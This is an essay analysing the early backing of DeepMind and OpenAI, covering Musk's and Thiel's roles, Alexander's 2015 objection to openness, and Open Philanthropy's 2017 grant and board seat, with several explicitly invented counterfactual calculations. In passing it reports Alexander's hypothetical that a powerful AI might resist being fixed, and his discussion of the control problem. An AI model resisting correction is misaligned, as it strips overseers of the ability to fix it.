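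Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself. Fortune (2023) quotes him as telling Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page. His offer looked risky because it was unclear whether he could raise enough money without Thiel. Hassabis could not have known in 2014 that an independent lab could raise enough, as OpenAI and Anthropic have since done with difficulty.

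The ethics board first met in August 2015. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Google had so far interfered little with DeepMind. The exception was DeepMind's health division, which Google took over in 2018, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. The division did not work on AGI, so the takeover did not break the agreement Hodson describes, but it suggests that DeepMind's independence was weak wherever the agreement did not apply.

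### What would have happened without the support

Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher, complains in *What just happened?* of "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals" inside AI companies. It is safest to consider several possible histories and ask what evidence supports each.

Without Thiel, DeepMind might never have started. Hassabis had already approached many investors, and the closest to a serious one was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who thought of AGI as finding God's algorithm. Thiel's own partners disliked the idea of a company in London, and Nosek had to persuade them. But the evidence of these refusals comes largely from people telling a success story, and early rejection makes such a story more appealing. Hassabis had also wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17, and he was unlikely to give up after one more refusal.

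If DeepMind would never have existed without its early supporters, they share responsibility for nearly everything it did. That includes AlphaFold, the system for predicting protein shapes that led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, and the fear of Google's lead that helped prompt Musk to found OpenAI. It doesn't include the whole AI race, since Hinton's group made its breakthrough in Toronto, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid far more for the group than DeepMind could. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though his reviewer is unconvinced. Critics would still have to show that the race would have been much slower or safer without DeepMind.

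A delay of a year or two seems more likely than no DeepMind at all. By late 2012 the auction had shown how much companies would pay for AI researchers, and the fashion for AI that put Thiel off would have made it easier for Hassabis to find another investor. The delay could still have hurt DeepMind, because a company that started in 2012 would have had to compete with Google for the best people. Hodson suggests that hiring them early may have been DeepMind's greatest achievement.

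Delaying DeepMind would have delayed AI as a whole by less. If the lab accounted for a tenth of the field's progress (a guess for illustration), holding it back by two years would have set the field back about two and a half months, or less if its researchers had done similar work elsewhere. In this scenario, the early support did modest harm by speeding up AI, and a modest gain in safety could have outweighed that harm.

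DeepMind might also have started on time with backers who cared less about safety. The real history was not so different, since Thiel, the largest early backer, wanted AI to come faster. Metz and colleagues credit the founders with the conditions of the Google sale, and Legg was worried about superintelligence before anyone invested, so a DeepMind with other investors would probably have asked for similar terms. Tallinn may have achieved something on the board that the public accounts leave out. Musk possibly helped bring about the sale he opposed, since *Book review* mentions that he boasted to Page about his investment. If other backers would have stepped in at once, the safety-minded investors deserve little blame for DeepMind's existence and little credit for its caution. But someone who takes credit for AlphaFold on the grounds that nobody else would have funded DeepMind cannot also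 deny speeding up AI by saying that others would have funded it.

### How the supporters have judged it since

In April 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that the labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research, and he complained that people who were worried in private avoided acting in public. He was judging his whole strategy of investing in AI companies, including Anthropic, and his reasons came from 2023. But he could have reached a similar conclusion about DeepMind much earlier, because Google became its only shareholder in 2014, which ended any influence he had as an investor. Such a sale was a normal result of success, so he could have foreseen the problem when he invested.

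Musk turned against the arrangement sooner. He made a profit on the sale but was angry at losing his say in DeepMind, according to Metz and colleagues. That complaint, too, rests on a risk that any minority investor takes. His warning about Page is harder to date, because Fortune took it from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, published after Musk and Page had fallen out.

Thiel's recorded judgment has little to do with safety. He told Mallaby that people with a mission tend to have one company inside them, and that for Hassabis it was the one that would build AGI. Thiel was praising Hassabis for persistence, a quality that many founders of failed companies also have. In 2009 Thiel feared that AI would come too slowly, and by that standard the investment went well.

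Metz and colleagues report Yudkowsky's introduction but not what he later thought of it. His warnings about AI in the years since do not settle whether he was wrong to make it. He can't plead ignorance as easily as most people in 2010 could, because he already took both the possibility and the danger of AGI seriously. In his favour, the founders shared his worries, and it was reasonable to prefer them to people who had none. But they meant to build AGI, and anyone who helped Hassabis could see this, because he called his talk at the 2010 summit "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI".

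## OpenAI: the founding in 2015 and the objections made at the time

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014, to build AGI first. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI".

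The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and from OpenAI's own blog posts. The two sides chose much of what became public, and some passages remain redacted. But the founders wrote these emails without knowing how OpenAI would turn out, which makes them better evidence of what people thought in 2015 than interviews given after a company has succeeded.

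### What the founders wanted and what the safety community gave them

In June 2015 Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people govern the technology. One of the five was Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. By November Altman was planning a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, with two outsiders to be elected later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

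Musk feared that one company would control a dangerous technology, and he tried to prevent this by building a competitor. His fear of AI was hard to separate from his rivalry with DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a non-profit that would work for humanity as a whole, share its patents and encourage its researchers to publish. The announcement said donors had committed $1 billion. A draft plan had mentioned $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), OpenAI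 says that as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, roughly an eighth of the pledge.

The safety community gave the founders ideas more than money. According to a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI Email Archives*, both Musk and Altman had read *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book on AI risk by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and both met him in 2015. Without that book and the circle around it, they might have worried less about who built AGI. But they made the decision to found OpenAI themselves, and the donors named at the launch were mostly technology investors and companies. Open Philanthropy did not make its grant until 2017. Holding the community responsible for OpenAI's founding therefore mainly means blaming it for persuading powerful people that AI mattered, rather than for funding a lab.

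Musk later sued, accusing Altman and his deputy of turning the charity he had paid for into a moneymaking business. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Some months later, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, Musk had not yet filed an appeal, a mediator was looking for a settlement, and unfair competition claims were still pending. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that a separate competition case brought by Musk's companies in Texas will go to trial on 15 March 2027. None of these cases is likely to settle whether founding OpenAI was wise.

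The emails show that the founders discussed a commercial structure early. Three weeks before the launch, Musk suggested a standard company with a non-profit beside it. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, another founder, reported that Musk now thought the non-profit form had been right at first but might not be any longer. Donors outside this group could not read those emails.

### Alexander's objection

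One way to test whether a danger was foreseeable is to check whether informed people described it in writing beforehand. For OpenAI, the best-known example is *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which Scott Alexander published on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after the launch.

Alexander objected to Altman's promise, made in an interview, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Altman and Musk thought this would stop any single person or company from gaining too much power. Alexander asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it seems safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to win. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests saves time. The hope was that the best researchers would side with Dr. Good and build a lead large enough to allow time for testing. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download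 the work and switch it on.

Publication is most dangerous if there is also a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from weak to overwhelmingly powerful AI, and if that AI is hard to control. Alexander's example of a hard takeoff was a system as smart as a cow on 1 January that, by 1 February, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and started building a ring around the sun. He argued from evolution that such a jump was possible. It took twenty million years to get from cows to spear-carrying hominids but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons, so the last stage might need little more than larger computers. The control problem is the difficulty of making a powerful AI do what its makers mean. Software seldom works as intended the first time, and an AI more capable than its makers might resist being fixed.

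If progress is slow and control is easy, openness does some good by spreading power. Alexander thought this benefit far too small to set against human extinction. One can write his trade-off with *p* for the probability of a hard takeoff with a difficult control problem, *L* for the loss that openness causes in that case, and *G* for its gain otherwise. Openness is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

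If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, openness is a bad bet whenever *p* is above about 0.1 per cent. The argument therefore does not depend on a hard takeoff being likely, and the lack of one so far does not refute it. Its estimate of *G*, the gain from openness, is easier to challenge. A reader who feared that one company could use AI to rule permanently would have put *G* much higher than Alexander did. He wrote that a world run by Google's Larry Page hardly compared with extinction.

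| What Alexander wrote in 2015 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Open publication would hand designs to careless developers | Partly true: rivals used OpenAI's published methods, but OpenAI kept most of its strongest models closed |
| AI might jump from animal level to superhuman within weeks | Not so far: capabilities grew over years, through many intermediate models |
| Competing teams were already rushing, at the expense of caution | Largely true of the rush; people dispute how much caution the labs gave up |
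| A powerful AI might resist correction | Unsettled |

In the 2015 post, Alexander treated OpenAI more as a symptom of the AI race than as its cause. People in the field had told him that competition was already heating up, and he saw the lab as "an act of desperation" by people trying to keep up. He did not predict that OpenAI would start a race, which was the charge he made in 2022 and 2023. He also did not warn that OpenAI would turn commercial, the failure that critics such as Stephen Fowler later called predictable.

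The objection reached the founders. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out sent Musk a link to the post and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He accepted that if a hard takeoff came and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help unscrupulous people. He answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sharing was still the right strategy for now, he wrote, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

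Sutskever's reply addresses the danger of publishing but not the danger of adding another competitor to a race. It also shows that Alexander was attacking a policy the founders did not intend to keep. He could not have known this, since Altman had said the opposite in public. Without private information, a critic may make a sound objection to the stated plan that does not apply to the real one.

The post also appeared after the founders had decided to start OpenAI but before the result, so they could have used it to change course but not to decide whether to begin. *Superintelligence* is better evidence for judging the decision itself, because it discussed the danger of AI races a year before the launch.

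### Other warnings, and some endorsements

Most other early critics had different worries. On 15 December 2015, Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) quoted the philosopher Patrick Lin, who asked who would get to define a good outcome for humanity and added that removing a financial incentive does not necessarily stop things from going wrong. In *OpenAI won’t benefit humanity without data-sharing*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence reported that experts welcomed the lab, but he argued that open algorithms were not enough without open data. Eleven days after Lin's remarks, the blog post *Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve* (2015) compared open AI to publishing the design of a nuclear bomb. Its author had not worried about killer AI until OpenAI appeared.

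Bostrom examined the subject more carefully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but warned that sharing code and science could tighten competition just as advanced AI arrived, leaving the winner no time for safety measures. The warning dates from 4 May 2016 or earlier, because O'Reilly's *Four short links* quoted the abstract that day.

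Ben Hoffman's 2017 blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* is the closest match to the later charge. Hoffman argued that a credible rival close behind DeepMind made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been on its own, and that OpenAI's published results would help create further rivals who might care less about safety. This objection does not depend on a hard takeoff, and it would still apply if OpenAI stopped publishing. Hoffman wrote the post more than five years before ChatGPT, but more than a year after OpenAI's founding.

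Informed people also defended openness. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing partly that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. He was right that the leading systems would need enormous computers, which a careless individual cannot get by downloading code. The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that the safety community disagreed about openness, and she thought the fear of concentrated power was justified. Someone following the debate in 2016 would have found good arguments for and against publishing, but much less discussion of whether the world needed another lab.

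### Counting the warnings that failed

A dated objection shows that someone saw a danger. It does not show that a sensible person should have acted on it, because people issue warnings about almost every ambitious project and mostly remember the ones that came true. To learn how much a warning is worth, one would have to choose a set of projects without looking at their results, collect every written warning about them, and count how many went badly with and without one. Suppose that the count for 100 projects came out like this:

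| | Went badly | Did not go badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gave a written warning | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| Nobody gave a written warning | 2 | 32 | 34 |

In this invented case, 18 of the 66 projects that drew a warning failed, or 27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of all projects. A warning is therefore a reason to look harder at a project, but not to abandon it. Someone who studied only the failures would find that 18 of 20, or 90 per cent, had drawn a warning, and might conclude that the critics were much better at predicting failure than they were.

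Nobody has made such a count for AI labs, and the few objections to OpenAI that people still link to cannot replace one. The count would also require someone who did not know the outcomes to judge which warnings were specific enough to be proven wrong.

A count of early predictions should include reassurances and boasts as well as objections. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing theorem and win programming competitions consistently, and there should be convincing chatbots. By July 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was new, at most the chatbots had arrived. AI has since met the predictions about the theorem and the competitions, so he was right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon. He also expected OpenAI to "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI, by the end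 of August 2017. Researchers are still working on them. The founders' forecasting record gives little reason to think they could have predicted their own lab's effects much better than their critics did.

A warning can also come true for the wrong reason. Alexander feared a careless developer running Dr. Good's published code, but OpenAI intensified the race mostly by selling access to models it kept closed. He deserves some credit for expecting harm from competition, but less than if he had foreseen how it would happen. The mechanism he described did operate on a small scale. In July 2017, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to train simulated bodies to run obstacle courses.

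Silence is even harder to interpret than a warning. Alexander hoped that the founders were "smarter than I am and know something I don't", and said he would not question the decisions of better-informed people. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, blames the community's silence on a fear of criticising powerful people. In *What just happened?* he admits he once downvoted a post critical of AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. If many people behaved this way, the bottom row of the table would contain projects that informed people privately thought were bad.

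Copies of the same dated document can differ, so their wording needs checking. In the launch statement now on OpenAI's site, the aim is for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted the statement on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and that copy has "as is possible safely". Alexander quoted the shorter wording within a week, so both versions probably date from around the launch, and "safely" was probably not deleted later. The opening sentences of Alexander's essay also differ slightly between the institute's copy and the one now on his blog, but only in style.

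### What would have happened without OpenAI

OpenAI could have failed at its launch. That day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join, to try to stop the project. He proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, and Altman replied that Sutskever had "just" given his word. Without him, the lab would have lost its research director and one of the two people mainly responsible for GPT-1, its first large language model (a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text).

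Without OpenAI, a similar lab under another name seems more likely than no lab. OpenAI itself was nearly a Y Combinator lab. In November 2015 Altman was still calling it YC AI, and Brockman was sending out job offers on Y Combinator's terms. If Musk had refused to take part, Altman would probably have opened something smaller, with less publicity and perhaps $100 million. If Altman had dropped the idea, Musk would still have had the motive that led him to try to buy DeepMind. Both men would have kept looking for an alternative to Google as long as Google seemed to be winning.

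The researchers might also have stayed with the large companies. According to Brockman's notes, Facebook had verbally offered one founding member about $1.25 million a year, while DeepMind had offered another $250,000. These people would have worked on AI anyway, so OpenAI changed where they worked and what they could choose to work on more than it changed the number of people in the field.

How much this matters depends on whether someone else would have scaled up language models at about the same time. Google had most of what it needed to do so. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In July of that year, Sutskever estimated that Google's Brain team had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, when OpenAI had 600. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and within a year Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had each built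 a larger language model. Google also described a capable chatbot, Meena, four months before OpenAI described GPT-3.

But the companies that quickly followed GPT-2 had already seen it, so their speed does not show that they would have gone the same way without it. Ngo recalls a colleague at DeepMind arguing in 2019 that AGI might be only about six years away, partly because larger models kept working better. His impression is that almost nobody there agreed except Shane Legg. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3 and led the effort to train on 10,000 processors. Google kept its chatbot Meena from the public. It had a profitable search engine, and so had less reason than a start-up to release a chatbot that made things up.

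Without OpenAI, language models of GPT-3's quality would therefore probably have arrived a year or two later, and a public race to sell them perhaps later still. When they started OpenAI, the founders could have foreseen that a new competitor might speed up AI development, but not that it would do so with chatbots. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that the field was "doing pretty badly with language", and in mid-2017 OpenAI's main projects were training AI to play a video game and to control a robot hand.

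Some invented numbers show how the scenarios combine. Suppose that without the founding there was a 20 per cent chance of no comparable lab, which would have delayed AI by two years, a 50 per cent chance of a similar lab and a delay of six months, and a 30 per cent chance that the researchers stayed at large companies, with a delay of one year. The expected speed-up from founding OpenAI is then

0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.95 years.

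The safety community's share of that speed-up depends on how much its ideas raised the chance of OpenAI being founded. If they raised it by 10 percentage points, they account for about five weeks of the speed-up, and if by 50 points, nearly six months. This estimate leaves out what the community's members did after joining OpenAI. Amodei justified larger models partly as a way to do better safety research, so the community may have sped up AI more by staffing OpenAI than by inspiring its founding.

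### A defence written before ChatGPT

Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, published a partial defence called *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. He conceded that most of the company's researchers worked on making AI more capable. But he denied that OpenAI was purely a business or that its leaders dismissed the risk of catastrophe, and he thought they understood the danger of a race. As an employee, Hilton had obvious reasons to see the company in a good light, but he wrote without knowing how events would turn out, and he made admissions that a mere advocate would have left out.

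His claim about the company's structure was formally accurate, since a non-profit board controlled the business. The board had less power in practice, as its failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 showed. On racing, Hilton wrote that GPT-3's release had drawn attention to large language models and made other developers more competitive. He believed OpenAI had not predicted this, and that doing so would have been difficult but not impossible.

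Hilton had also been first author on the announcement of WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, which its team presented partly as a way to make AI more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. When OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, it set off the same kind of competition as GPT-3 had, on a far larger scale, and this time OpenAI had reason to expect this from its recent experience.

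## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a broader proposal, which it announced in March 2017, fifteen months after OpenAI's launch. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend as it chose, and Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance.

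Open Philanthropy (2017) published a summary of its reasoning because the grant was so large and unusual. No other early decision to support an AI lab left such a full record, so readers can check the argument as it stood in 2017 without relying on anyone's memory. The summary is limited as evidence, however, because the person who investigated the grant reviewed the text but did not write it. OpenAI's staff also read it before publication, so it was unlikely to contain blunt criticism of OpenAI.

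### The case for buying influence

Open Philanthropy expected more of the benefit to come from the partnership than from what OpenAI did with the money. It wanted close ties with a lab outside universities and government that employed leading researchers, was advancing the state of the art and was openly trying to build transformative AI. By this it meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit best, with Vicarious, a more secretive lab, as a possible third. Google owned DeepMind outright, so of the two, only OpenAI could offer a donor a board seat.

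Open Philanthropy made such a large grant partly because it thought that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, it wrote, OpenAI was fairly likely to become extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought that nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away. A funder with a place inside a leading lab could react to whatever happened, while one that had backed a single line of research might have chosen the wrong one.

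The forecast about OpenAI deserves credit. In 2017 the lab was mostly working on a video-game bot and a robot hand, and few people had put in writing that it might matter more than the whole field of AI safety. One correct forecast doesn't prove that the forecasters had good judgment, but critics who call the grant foolish should take it into account.

The weaker part of the argument is the step from a board seat to safer AI. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to speak up for alignment research, policy analysis and good basic research. This plan depended on persuasion, and Open Philanthropy did not explain what he could do if that failed. His share of the votes also shrank. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* list him as one of five directors in 2017, but at least nine people served as directors at some point in 2021, the last year he appears.

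### Doubts, personal ties and follow-up

Open Philanthropy recorded one substantial doubt, which was that it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI widely. It thought this might prove a promising way to reduce risk or the opposite. Its short list of sources includes Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, so the grantmakers knew the best-known objection to the lab. They believed OpenAI had since moved closer to their view, and the founders' private emails about openness suggest the grantmakers were right.

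Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. He was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most promising labs largely on its technical advisers' views. Two of the people best placed to warn that the grant might speed up a dangerous technology therefore worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also consulted other labs and safety organisations, which may have balanced their advice.

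The same ties gave the grantmakers private information, since someone who lives with two of a lab's researchers learns things about its leaders that aren't in public announcements. Fowler later criticized the funder, arguing that people so close to OpenAI should have seen more than the public did. The ties also led to Open Philanthropy losing its board seat. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic.

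For the follow-up, Open Philanthropy set itself three questions:

- Had the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, or to Open Philanthropy's own thinking?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading research groups?
- How far did its leaders agree with Open Philanthropy about the main risks?

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. In the deeper review, it would consider whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it to become one. These are sensible questions, but neither covers whether the grant had made AI arrive sooner.

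### The missing estimate of harm

The summary contains no estimate of how much the money might speed up AI, how likely the partnership was to work, or how many people might join OpenAI because a respected funder had endorsed it. It also contains no conditions that would apply if OpenAI stopped being a non-profit. Open Philanthropy wrote that general support for OpenAI was "likely beneficial on its own", which implies that it did not expect the lab's progress to do net harm, but it gave no argument for this.

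Even rough numbers would have shown how much depended on the gap. Suppose OpenAI had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a leading lab, the seat would then have a 5 per cent chance of changing a major decision, and the change would lower the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit is

0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.1 percentage points.

Suppose also that each month AI arrives earlier raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 points, because people have less time to prepare. If the grant brings AI forward by one month on average, the harm is half the benefit. If it brings AI forward by three months, the harm is 0.15 points and the grant is a mistake. All these numbers are invented, and a grantmaker in 2017 could have defended quite different ones, but stating them would have let readers see which assumption the decision depended on.

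The omission matters more because Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by the chance that transformative AI would come soon. If it did come soon, influence over OpenAI would be more valuable, but losing a few months of preparation to a speed-up would probably also do more harm. The summary discusses only the value of influence.

Open Philanthropy may have cared less about speed because it thought catastrophe unlikely. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that its funding rested on poorly founded beliefs that AGI was probably at least thirty years away and that the risk of ruin was below 10 per cent. Someone who had seen some of the organisation's work from inside replied that a thirty-year median and a risk of about 10 per cent were fair summaries of its views around 2020, but that it deserved praise for working so much on the possibility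 of AGI within two decades when almost everyone else ignored it. These recollections are about 2020, so they are only indirect evidence of what the grantmakers believed in 2017.

Somebody may also have made an estimate and kept it private. Another participant in that discussion remembered a confidential talk in 2018, given by people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but wanted this kept quiet, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the warning that it was dangerous. That fear would be a better reason to withhold a forecast than to omit any mention that a grant to an AI lab might speed up AI.

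### Fowler's charge and Shlegeris's reply

When Stephen Fowler criticized the grant in 2024, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied by quoting the grant page. Open Philanthropy had not argued that OpenAI should go faster, so Shlegeris asked what was wrong with the grant itself. He said that "OAI is bad" would not be enough to show a problem with the grant.

If a lab will do harm with or without a grant, a seat on its board may be more valuable, because there is more harm to prevent. A critic of the grant therefore has to show that the money or credibility it gave OpenAI contributed to more harm than the board seat could be expected to prevent. To fault the grantmakers' judgment as well, the critic has to show that this was clear when they made the decision.

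Fowler agreed that his post had been ambiguous and gave more specific reasons. Some rely on facts available in 2017, and others on later events.

| Fowler's reason | Date of the evidence | Its weight in judging the 2017 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and people rarely turn down great profit or power | Before 2017 | Considerable, though OpenAI was then a non-profit |
| The money went directly to a group trying to build AGI | 2017 | Considerable |
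| $30 million could have done more elsewhere | 2017 | Depends on what the seat was worth |
| Open Philanthropy took open-source AGI seriously | 2017 | None, since Fowler withdrew the point |
| The partnership led people to work at OpenAI | After 2017 | Some, because the effect was foreseeable |
| The grant let OpenAI look safer than it was | After 2017 | Some, for the same reason |
| The board could not remove Sam Altman | 2023 | Little, and Shlegeris noted that the attempt might have succeeded |

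Fowler withdrew the point about open-source AGI after another participant quoted Open Philanthropy's passage on it. Fowler had read the words "may turn out to be a promising strategy" as a sign that the grantmakers took a foolish idea seriously, but accepted that they may only have been disagreeing with it politely.

Fowler calculated that $30 million could have paid for an organisation the size of MIRI for about ten years at its 2017 budget, or about four years at its 2020 budget. It could also have bought a Super Bowl advertisement about AI safety every year for three to five years. The comparison shows how large the grant was for such a small field, but not that the alternatives were better, since Open Philanthropy valued the board seat more than the research that $30 million would pay for.

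The argument about profit and power is harder to dismiss. Someone in the discussion objected that OpenAI was not a profit-seeking company when it received the grant. Fowler answered that a non-profit is still a small group of private citizens making decisions without political accountability, and that any group close to building AGI would face enormous temptations. The founders' account supports him. OpenAI (2024) says they realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. OpenAI published this account in response to Elon Musk's lawsuit, and it helped the company argue that a commercial arm was unavoidable. If the account is accurate, the lab's leaders were losing confidence in the non-profit model at about the time Open Philanthropy announced its grant to a non-profit. Nothing public shows whether they told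 Karnofsky before he agreed to the grant.

The evidence supports a mild criticism of the grant but doesn't show that it was obviously bad. Open Philanthropy published a serious argument for the grant without addressing the most serious argument against it, the worry about a race, which people concerned with AI had discussed for years. One participant in the dispute suggested judging leaders by how they treat opposing views. By that standard the 2017 record is mixed, because Open Philanthropy did cite a critic and admit a disagreement about openness.

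### How much the money mattered

Critics and defenders also disagree about what OpenAI would have done without the $30 million. Soon after the announcement, Ben Hoffman, who wrote *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, discussed the price of the board seat in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, but only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI seemed to have. He concluded that OpenAI could not have wanted the money very much, and had given Open Philanthropy the seat in exchange for the endorsement of a funder with a reputation for caring about safety.

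The grant's size relative to others troubled some of Hoffman's readers, because Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 the year before, one-sixtieth as much. A reader suggested that OpenAI had to compete for machine-learning researchers, who cost far more than mathematicians. This was true, since OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016. High salaries explain why OpenAI could use more money, but a funder worried about AI would still need a reason to provide it.

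Hoffman's figure of 3 per cent was badly wrong because most of the $1 billion pledged never arrived, though he could not have known this. The tax filings collected by ProPublica give the real amounts. The last column assumes that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each calendar year.

| Year | Gifts to the OpenAI non-profit | Spending | Grant as a share of gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | – |
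| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 30% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 20% |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | 30% |

Over the three years, the grant made up about a quarter of all gifts to OpenAI. Spending fell in 2019 because OpenAI set up a for-profit company that year. In early 2017, OpenAI had accounts for only one full year, 2016, when it received less than $14 million. Anyone who saw those accounts would have known that the grant's $10 million a year was a major addition. Open Philanthropy wrote only that it was comfortable with its share of the funding and that OpenAI had significant other revenue.

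OpenAI's plans at the time show what such sums could buy. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it computing worth $60 million at list prices for $10 million over three years, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In July 2017, Sutskever wanted to increase the lab's graphics processors from 600 to 5,000. He estimated that the equipment would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. One annual payment from Open Philanthropy would have covered most of the purchase.

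These figures make it hard to believe that the money was useless, but they don't show that it changed anything, because another donor might have supplied it. The commenter who put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up at "effectively 0%" appears to be Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant. The commenter refers to the funder as "we" and draws on its old messages. The narrow claim is right whoever made it. OpenAI had already been running for more than a year when the grant was announced, so it can't have needed the grant to start.

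The commenter also believed that the grant had basically no effect on the speed of AI. According to the commenter, Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join but would not have minded a refusal. The commenter thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company before 2019, or the original donors would have given more. Another participant asked why OpenAI would give away something as valuable as a board seat if it had easier ways to raise money. The commenter answered that young companies routinely give board seats to major investors and want good relations with them.

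### Drawing from an urn

A critic in the same exchange thought that this account made research sound too predictable. He or she compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for an extremely impressive model that attracts large investors. The chance of at least one winner in *n* draws is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The $30 million pays for 30 draws. Its effect depends on how many draws OpenAI could have afforded anyway.

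| Other money | Chance of a winner without the grant | Chance with the grant | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26.0% | 26.0 |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

Someone who believed in the $1 billion pledge could therefore reasonably ignore the effect of the money. OpenAI's actual income was much closer to the middle row. By the end of 2018, before Microsoft invested its first billion, the non-profit had received about $97 million, including $20 million from Open Philanthropy if it paid on schedule. In the urn model, removing the $20 million lowers the chance of success from 62 to 54 per cent. If other donors had replaced half of it, the chance would have been 58 per cent.

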